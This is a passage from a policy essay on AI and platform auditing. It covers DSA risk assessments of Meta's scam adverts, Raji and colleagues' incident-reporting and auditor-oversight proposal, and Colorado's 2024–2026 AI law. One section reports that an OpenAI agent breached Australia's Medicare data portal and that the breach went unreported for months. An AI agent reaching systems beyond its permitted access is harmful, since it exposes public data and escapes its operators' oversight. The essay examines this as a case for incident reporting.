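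Someone would still have to define a scam, and it should not be Meta. Singapore's police once gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, according to articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Meta's staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology companies. An auditor who used Meta's rules would have counted about three quarters of the police's examples as acceptable.

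Regulators would also have to decide what rate is too high. This kind of measure works for harms that a reviewer can recognise in a single advertisement, but I doubt anyone could write an equally simple one for effects on an election. Raji and colleagues add that overly detailed standards can turn auditing into box-ticking. Still, scams are one of the easier cases, and the DSA's auditors have no agreed measure even for them.

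### Checks between the yearly reports

Scammers change their methods much faster than companies write reports. Paul O'Brien, who leads financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, told McNamara and colleagues that a scammer may run one advertisement for a few hours, then replace it with another version. A single advertisement can have more than 50 versions. A yearly audit can check whether Meta has a sensible way of dealing with these changes, but any list of current tactics will be out of date by the time the public reads it.

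More frequent audits would help most if companies did not know when to expect them. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care. Meta's cleaning of the Ad Library in Japan looks like a similar effort to prepare for inspection.

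Suppose the Commission took a random sample of 10,000 advertisement views every month, on an unannounced date, from records that included deleted advertisements. Meta could improve the result only by showing fewer scams to everyone or by falsifying its records. At one minute per advertisement, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to check the sample, or roughly a month of full-time work. That is far less than the 20,000 hours Meta says its staff spent on one audit, although difficult cases would take longer than a minute.

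A monthly figure covers only the harms someone has thought to measure. If fraudsters moved from advertisements to conversations with chatbots, the scam rate would fall even though people kept losing money. A yearly assessment that looks for new risks would therefore still be useful.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot reach

Meta built the advertising system that it has to assess, but a city government assessing CV-screening software under the EU AI Act will depend on information from the vendor. Article 13 will require the vendor to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. These will help, but the city may learn little from the system's accuracy for other customers if many of its own applicants have foreign qualifications.

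Raji and colleagues describe a way to test a system without taking possession of it. The US standards agency, NIST, tests face recognition by having companies run their models through a special interface that protects the models. A vendor of hiring software could offer its customers a similar interface. The city could submit 2,000 old applications and compare the scores of different groups without seeing the model. It would have to repeat the test after each major update, so the contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance.

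Even with access, the city would still need to know what to look for. NIST tested face recognition for years before it first measured demographic differences in 2019, after the *Gender Shades* study of commercial products. It found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A small town with no statistician could easily fail to check hiring software for similar differences.

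Albert reports that researchers who want to check an audit have found it hard to work out what methods and evidence the DSA's auditors used, because the published descriptions are so vague. A researcher who doubts an auditor's conclusion can apply for the platform's data, but she must pass a vetting process that has been very slow so far. The DSA gives her no right to the auditor's working papers.

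Raji and colleagues suggest a public register containing at least a summary of every audit, with fuller access for people a regulator has vetted. They cite research on the accounting firm PwC, whose audits for companies missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Confidentiality then prevented others from checking the results.

A register of summaries would be useful in the United States, where companies can keep AI audits secret. It would add much less to the DSA, which already requires companies to publish audit reports. Researchers using the DSA need the evidence behind those reports. An auditor who had judged 10,000 advertisements could publish a list of them, and a sceptical academic could look at a few hundred and see whether she agreed. An auditor could not do the same with private ChatGPT conversations, so the public would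 have to rely on someone with the authority to inspect the auditor's files.

### Services below the threshold

The DSA's yearly assessments and audits apply only to very large services. Smaller platforms must still deal with reports of illegal content, but no outside firm checks how they manage systemic risks. Limiting the rules this way made sense because it concentrates on the companies that reach the most people, but it also means scammers can move to smaller platforms.

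Google introduced identity checks for financial advertisers in Ireland in October 2024. According to O'Brien, this reduced some kinds of investment scams on its search engine, but the advertisements moved to Meta. Advertisements also moved across borders in Meta's experiments in Taiwan, described in Carrier Management. When new rules there blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the advertisements more often to people in other countries. If Meta started checking every advertiser in the EU, some scammers would probably try smaller platforms next.

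Lowering the threshold would make many small companies pay for audits designed for large ones. Raji and colleagues propose choosing some audits based on complaints or estimated risk instead. Suppose a marketplace with three million users attracts 600 credible scam reports a month, while a social network with 100 million users attracts 5,000. That is 200 reports per million users for the marketplace and 50 for the network. A regulator could order an audit of only the marketplace's fraud controls, which would cost far less than a full DSA audit.

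Complaints are an imperfect guide, however. People in poor and minority neighbourhoods in the United States were less likely than others to report street problems to city hotlines. A platform with a prominent reporting button will also look worse than one that hides its button. Banks and police hear from victims whichever platform the scammers used, so their reports would correct some of this.

### The proposal by Raji and colleagues

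Inioluwa Deborah Raji presented several of these fixes as a single proposal at a Stanford conference in November 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) summarises it as a national incident reporting system, an oversight board for auditors, and data access arranged by a regulator. Raji and colleagues set out the evidence for these ideas the following year, with the United States in mind.

The incident system would let outsiders file complaints about algorithms in one place. Regulators would prioritize products that drew repeated complaints, perhaps by inviting auditors to bid to audit them or by offering bounties. Some evidence suggests that complaints are informative enough for this purpose. Complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and the US system for reporting adverse reactions to vaccines has picked up real safety problems.

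The board would decide who counts as an auditor and what a proper audit involves. It could require auditors to change clients after a time, forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who broke the rules. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services and studies disagree on whether it improves their quality. They want public interest groups, law firms and journalists to be eligible as well as academics, a much wider group than the DSA allows to apply for non-public data.

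Accredited auditors would then get access through the regulator, limited to what each audit needed. An auditor who sold a company's secrets or used its data for anything but the audit could lose accreditation. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could share some of its access with qualified auditors, since it already had a database of consumer complaints and legal powers to obtain information.

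The three pieces depend on each other, as the scam advertisements illustrate. Suppose the EU had adopted the proposal in 2023. Banks, police forces and victims would have sent in reports, and Facebook and Instagram would probably have stood out within months. The board would have commissioned an audit on one question, such as how well Meta detects accounts that post scams in bulk. It would have chosen an auditor with no contract with Meta, and the Commission would have arranged access to deleted advertisements and advertisers' payment details. A year later, another auditor could have repeated the measurement.

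Under the DSA, most reports go to the company instead. The law gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national coordinators appoint. Flaggers told McNamara and colleagues that Meta accepts only 20 web addresses per report. At that rate, the Austrian researchers would have needed almost 32,000 reports to flag every advertisement they found. Reporting the pages behind the advertisements is more efficient. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), reports from one flagger, Lithuania's Debunk.org, led Meta in 2025 to take down 26,255 pages with an estimated 5.9 million advertisements.

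Meta still decides what to do with each report. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, by BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, says that Meta rejected reports on nearly 43% of the advertisements that BEUC's researchers flagged as illegal. Some of those reports may have been wrong. An independent database would keep the rejected reports, so an auditor could check a sample. Auditors have noticed problems with this duty at other companies too. KPMG lists the handling of trusted flaggers among the obligations with the most negative conclusions in the second round of audits.

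The proposal has two serious gaps. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation or the industry should implement it, and an audit under their system would not by itself require a company to change anything. Meta could reject the auditor's recommendations, as X did. In Europe, the Commission could press companies to make changes, but only if it acted on audits faster than it has so far.

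The other gap is that people can report only harms they notice. Someone who has lost €15,000 to a fake investment will eventually find out, but, as in New York, an applicant scored unfairly by hiring software may never know. Incident reports would therefore direct auditors towards visible harms and away from some kinds of discrimination. Raji and colleagues recognise part of this problem and say companies need to disclose where they use algorithms. Random audits of hiring tools would also help, because they would not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

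### What incident reporting would add to the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

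Assessments, audits and data access could have done little to shorten that delay. OpenAI might have listed this kind of breach as a risk in an assessment, but Australia still would not have known from it that one had happened. An auditor might have found the record months later. A regulator that can demand documents has to suspect something before it knows which ones to demand.

A prompt report would have let Australian officials check what the agent had reached, close the weakness and warn other agencies with similar portals. New York's law on frontier AI gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. A similar Australian rule could have cut the delay after OpenAI learned of the breach from about three months to three days, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

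Existing reporting duties fit this case badly. The EU AI Act and the American state laws require reports to authorities in Brussels or in the state concerned, and none of these authorities has to notify Canberra. The duties also apply to serious incidents, so a developer could argue that a breach with minor effects does not qualify. A better rule would require the developer to tell whoever runs the affected system, in any country, and to record the event in a shared database even if the damage was small.

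Small incidents are worth collecting because they show auditors where to look. An agent that enters a health portal with little effect in June might enter a hospital network in December. An auditor who knew about the first case could ask what permissions the agent had, whether OpenAI's monitoring had detected the breach, and whether other agents had behaved similarly. Raji and colleagues mention the US aviation safety reporting system as one model. That system gives people who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a developer may decide not to report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

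### The comparison with financial auditors

The board in this proposal resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and did not want to lose such a valuable client. The table compares the arrangement that followed with DSA audits and with what Raji and colleagues recommend.

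| | Audits of US public companies | DSA audits | The proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The company | Preferably a regulator, an accreditation body or a central fund |
| Who oversees auditors | The PCAOB | No dedicated body, though the Commission can question them | An oversight board |
| Limit on long relationships | The lead partner must rotate | A firm may serve for ten consecutive years | The board decides |
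| What happens if the auditor does poor work | The PCAOB inspects firms and can publish defects they do not fix within 12 months | No routine inspections | The board can discipline the auditor |
| What the public sees | The audit report and the lead partner's name | The audit report, sometimes with redactions | At least a summary in a register |

Inspection appears to improve audits. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. Its inspections also led some weaker firms to leave the market. Outsiders could not have achieved these results by reading published audit reports, because a poor audit can end with the same confident conclusion as a good one.

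A British case shows why somebody needs to check auditors' evidence. Albert notes that in late 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. The case was unrelated to X, which had recently hired BDO as its DSA auditor. But faked evidence would be much harder to discover in a DSA audit, because nobody has the job of routinely comparing auditors' conclusions with their evidence.

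The PCAOB did not stop companies from paying their own auditors, and Raji and colleagues want to go further than finance has on this point. Good evidence supports them. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. If a central fund had paid auditors and an independent body had appointed them, X could not have replaced a critical auditor with a firm it expected to withhold its conclusions.

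Copying the PCAOB would still leave AI auditors without an equivalent of accounting principles. In financial auditing, companies follow accounting principles when they record a sale, and auditors follow separate auditing standards when they check the companies' figures. The PCAOB inspects the auditors' work, and its inspections are useful partly because the accounting principles already exist.

The Commission's audit rules give DSA auditors a version of auditing standards, but the auditors have very little that corresponds to accounting principles. No rule specifies how Meta should count scam advertisements or what to include in the total. An oversight board could therefore criticise an auditor for checking too few advertisements, but could not say whether Meta had counted the scams correctly. Someone needs to write the equivalent of accounting principles for the main systemic risks, which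 would make a board much more effective.

### Getting the money back

Even an excellent audit would not compensate victims. McNamara and colleagues report that Paolo, a retired banker in Italy, lost €15,000 after clicking on a Facebook advertisement about bitcoin. If the Commission fines Meta, none of the money will go to him. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a company's breach of the law, but Paolo would have to sue and prove that Meta's failure caused his loss. O'Brien says that victims can rarely identify the advertisement, which they often saw months earlier. The missing records in Meta's Ad Library make it even harder to identify.

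Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body. According to GASA's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation*, one such body disagreed with platforms' decisions to leave up suspected scams in 36 cases, or 80% of those it reviewed. The sample is small, and people are more likely to appeal against bad decisions than good ones. Such an appeal might get an advertisement removed, but it would not recover Paolo's savings.

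The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would create another route, through the banks. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, normally within 15 business days. National governments adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the rules on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December.

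Banks could then recover some of these losses from online services. McCann FitzGerald's *Payment Services Directive 3* explains that a platform would have to compensate banks if it failed to remove fraudulent content that someone had reported to it. Freshfields notes that negotiators considered wider liability for technology companies but mostly decided against it. A bank is a far better claimant than Paolo because it has lawyers and can combine evidence from hundreds of customers.

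Paolo would probably not benefit from the main refund rule, because he thought he was buying bitcoin, not speaking to his bank. He might have a claim if his bank lacked proper fraud controls. The bank's claim against Meta would also depend on someone having reported the advertisement while it was still online, which is difficult when scammers replace it within hours. The incident database that Raji and colleagues propose would also help here, because it could show that Meta had already received reports about the same advertiser or nearly identical advertisements.

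The regulation would also require very large services to carry financial advertisements only from authorised companies. This should stop some scams before anyone loses money, but O'Brien describes an advertisement for a trip through Connemara that led to a financial scam. A platform that checked only financial advertisers would let it through. In 2023, Taiwan required checks on financial advertisers. It was dissatisfied with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers the following year.

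Verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in Meta's tests, according to Carrier Management. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scams in advertising over a year, though it had also introduced its own AI scanner and a public reporting portal. The Commission now suggests verification as one way for Meta to comply with the DSA. According to internal documents, Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks, and doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. The DSA's maximum fine on that year's revenue would be about $9.9 billion, but the Commission fined X only €120 million and Temu €200 million. A company that expects a fine as small as those has little financial reason to verify its advertisers before a law or a final decision forces it to.

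## Whether the combination takes the place of stronger rules

Taiwan requires Meta to verify every advertiser, while the DSA requires it to assess the risk of scams and mostly lets it decide how to respond. In 2023 the AI Now Institute warned that laws like the DSA could crowd out rules like Taiwan's.

### AI Now's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Impact assessments, audits and data access regulate a company's procedures and put few limits on what it may do.
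2. A company can treat these procedures as a cost of doing business and leave its products as they are.
3. The work of finding harm shifts to researchers and to the communities that suffer the harm, who have the fewest resources.
4. Lawmakers and campaigners put their effort into these instruments and neglect bans, liability and limits on market power.

AI Now objects to making the instruments the main policy, but it does not want to abolish them. It considers researchers' access to platform data necessary, wants the law to protect scraping, and approves of narrow inspections such as the one at Trivago.

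The text of the laws mostly supports AI Now's claim that they regulate only procedure, although even the DSA contains some substantive rules, such as its ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

The largest companies can clearly absorb the cost of an audit. At $200 an hour, the 20,000 hours that Meta says its staff spent on its first DSA audit would cost $4 million, or about 0.0025% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $160 billion. A start-up with ten employees that spent 1,000 hours on an assessment would use about 5% of their working year. A procedural rule can therefore burden a small competitor far more than the company lawmakers were worried about.

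The low cost matters because there is little sign so far that the procedures improve the products. The Commission says the risk of scams on Facebook and Instagram hardly changed over four yearly assessments, and X rejected its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk.

The evidence that work has shifted to outsiders is mixed. Researchers in Austria counted Meta's fraudulent advertisements, and Cornell students searched for New York employers' missing audits. But outsiders did this kind of work before the laws existed, usually with fewer rights, and the DSA at least makes companies pay for audits. AI Now argues more convincingly that people harmed by AI systems give up time to take part in audits and can make a product look legitimate by doing so, but gain no power to stop it.

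The claim that the combination displaces stronger rules is the hardest to test because it concerns laws that nobody passed. AI Now's main evidence is that the industry welcomed the instruments. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks. This shows what companies preferred, but not that lawmakers would otherwise have passed bans. Crenshaw has also been much less welcoming to mandatory rules than to voluntary frameworks.

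### Audit-washing and ritual

A weak audit can make stronger rules seem unnecessary. In their paper for the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Tréhu call it "audit-washing" when a company gains credit from an audit without doing the work. Such an audit gives false assurance that the company is obeying the law, and can even be used to excuse the harm it should have exposed.

Their longest example is a civil rights audit of Facebook whose auditors were critical and independent. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their 89-page final report in July 2020, Murphy and Cacace described Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights".

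But nothing obliged Facebook to act on the report. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on them. A year later, revelations about the company by the whistleblower Frances Haugen led to the same criticisms again.

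Even an honest audit can therefore help a company's reputation more than it helps the public, if the company can announce that it commissioned the audit and then ignore the difficult parts. Goodman and Tréhu blame the lack of agreed standards and of any way to enforce changes. They still think good audits could transform technology as much as financial audits transformed business.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, was more sceptical in *The Audit Society* (1997). He studied how auditing spread rapidly in Britain from the 1980s, reaching hospitals, universities and local government. He called audits "rituals of verification" because they often reassure people without revealing much about what an organisation does. AI Now cites the book when it asks why developers would change a product in ways that conflict with their company's business goals.

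This can happen even when everyone is honest. An auditor cannot watch every treatment in a hospital, so it checks the hospital's own system for monitoring quality. The hospital then has a reason to produce the records that auditors look for. It may leave this to a compliance department while the doctors carry on as before, or the doctors may start to neglect whatever the records do not measure. If a scandal reveals that the auditors missed something, people usually demand better audits and seldom ask whether auditing was the right remedy.

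Much of this fits the DSA. Its auditors have largely checked whether companies documented a process for assessing risk, and critics have responded by proposing an oversight board and unannounced checks. Power's theory would predict those proposals, but they might still work. The reform tested in the randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also led factories to pollute less, so audits can be more than a ritual.

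### The case for procedure

The three instruments can supply the evidence lawmakers need for stronger rules. Lawmakers can hardly ban a harmful design before they know that companies use it and what it does to people. The proposed KIDS Act would ban purely engagement-based feeds for children, a provision that grew out of the TikTok investigation. Here a mainly procedural law, the DSA, led to a proposal for a ban, the opposite of what AI Now feared.

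However, liability can also produce evidence that procedural duties do not. The most revealing documents about TikTok and Meta came from American lawsuits, not from the companies' DSA assessments. Those assessments left the companies a lot of discretion, as Selbst predicted. A country that relied on procedural duties alone would lose this source of evidence.

Regulators can also enforce a procedure before anyone proves harm. Suppose the screening company's software marks down women. A rejected applicant who wants to sue must first discover that software scored her, and then show that it treated women worse. A regulator could penalise the company much earlier if it had skipped testing that the law required. The Commission's fine on Temu for a poor risk assessment did not depend on finding an injured customer.

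Lawmakers can also combine procedural requirements with bans. The EU AI Act prohibits several practices, including some kinds of social scoring. It also prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban as covering job applicants, so the screening company may score CVs if it follows the Act's procedures, but may not score candidates' facial expressions for enthusiasm.

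These bans have applied since February 2025, while the EU has postponed most of the procedural duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. If procedure had displaced stronger rules in Europe, lawmakers would probably have delayed or dropped the bans instead. The EU also adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, the same year as the DSA, to limit how the largest platforms can use their market power.

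American states still pass bans. Minnesota has prohibited "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the law took effect on 1 August 2026 and that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

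But few people defend nudification. AI Now is more concerned about profitable and widely used products, such as hiring software and recommender systems, and lawmakers have been much slower to restrict those.

### Objections from industry and the US government

Industry groups and the US government argue instead that these duties already go too far. On 26 October 2026, for example, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had not estimated what it would cost to comply with the draft rules for its new AI law, and that it would finish the rules only shortly before they applied. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

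Industry's complaint about expense is reasonable, especially for small organisations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law covers businesses and non-profits of any size. California's rules on automated decisions generally exempt a business with annual revenue below about $28 million, unless it handles large amounts of personal data or earns most of its revenue from selling such data. Procedures can be expensive for a small employer, as industry argues, and still barely affect Meta, as AI Now argues.

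The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because most of these laws already protect them. Colorado's new law lets an employer withhold a trade secret from a rejected applicant as long as it tells her it has withheld something. The DSA lets companies redact their published reports and allows the use of secure environments when researchers access data.

The third complaint is about free speech. A company that faces a fine of up to 6% of its turnover for mishandling a vaguely defined risk, such as harm to public debate, may remove lawful posts to be safe. This concern is serious because platforms already remove a lot of material wrongly, as YouTube's reversals on appeal show.

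But the DSA also makes companies assess threats to freedom of expression. The fines on X and Temu were for matters such as advertising transparency, access to data and illegal products, not for leaving up lawful opinions. The Commission's ongoing investigation into how X manages systemic risks will be a better test of whether the DSA is used to punish lawful speech.

In the United States, xAI made a related argument against Colorado's 2024 AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the company sued on 9 April 2026, claiming among other things that the law compelled speech, discriminated by viewpoint and was too vague. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race or sex while exempting some discrimination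 intended to increase diversity.

### Colorado's law from 2024 to 2026

Colorado is a useful test of the displacement claim because its legislators considered impact assessments, a liability rule and simple disclosure within two years.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the original act, whose central, substantive rule required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If an employer completed an impact assessment, ran a risk management programme and met the act's other procedural requirements, it would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. An employer with good records would therefore have been harder to hold responsible, which is close to what AI Now feared.

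Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Polis, the attorney general and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised almost immediately to revise it. Negotiations between businesses and consumer groups failed in the 2025 regular session.

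At a special session that August, Rodriguez tried to replace the act with a bill that relied on disclosure and liability. It would have removed the legal protection for companies that followed the procedures. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology companies warned that AI development would leave Colorado, because no other US jurisdiction had such a liability provision. Facing defeat, Rodriguez changed the bill to instead delay the original act from February to June 2026.

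This episode counts against the displacement claim. Legislators were considering a liability rule, and it appears to have failed because industry opposed it, not because legislators were satisfied with impact assessments. But the episode also gives AI Now some support, since companies wanted to keep the protection that the procedures offered. Once a law offers such protection, companies have a reason to defend the procedures against stricter alternatives.

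By the spring of 2026, xAI was suing and the attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement. Polis had convened a working group at the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and the group drafted a replacement in meetings that were not fully public. The legislature passed it in less than two weeks, by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

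The table compares the two acts using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and a list of the deleted duties in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group.

| Rule | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Impact assessments and risk management programmes | Yes | Removed |
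| Reports to the attorney general about discrimination the company discovers | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Notice that software influences the decision | Yes | Yes, with an explanation of its role within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Right to correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a bad outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Fault divided between developer and user in discrimination cases | No | Yes |

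The legislature removed the main substantive duty and most of the procedures. Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, told a committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blames technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation in Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay its AI Act. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination.

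The new act did add a rule on liability. Suppose the screening company sells its software to a hotel in Denver, and a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 for discrimination under existing law. If the court finds the software company 70% at fault, that company would generally owe $70,000 and the hotel $30,000. The act voids contract terms that would make the hotel pay the software company's share. But the software company is liable only if the hotel used the product as the company intended or marketed it.

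The applicant may still struggle to win. She can find out the software's name and the categories of personal data it used, but neither shows whether it rejects women more often than men. The hotel no longer has to write an impact assessment, which might have shown this. Colorado has clarified who is liable for discrimination but removed a duty that could have helped to prove it. This supports the argument that liability needs the evidence that procedures produce.

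Enforcement will also be modest. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Individuals cannot sue under the act itself. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the act because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he wanted consumers to have the right to sue.

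Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The dispute has continued over the detailed rules. On the day Crenshaw asked for more time, EPIC and two other groups complained that the draft would let companies evade responsibility. In July the Trump administration had singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a proposal against state AI laws, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), although the state had repealed the ban two months earlier.

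Colorado therefore mostly replaced its procedural duties with weaker rules. Industry groups there resisted the original act, the liability bill and then the details of the compromise, whereas AI Now's account suggests that companies would accept procedures to avoid something stronger. A simple prohibition on discriminatory AI, like the one in Illinois, might have lasted longer because it would have given businesses less paperwork to complain about. But the Justice Department's case targeted the duty to prevent discrimination, so a shorter law with the same duty could have met the same federal opposition.
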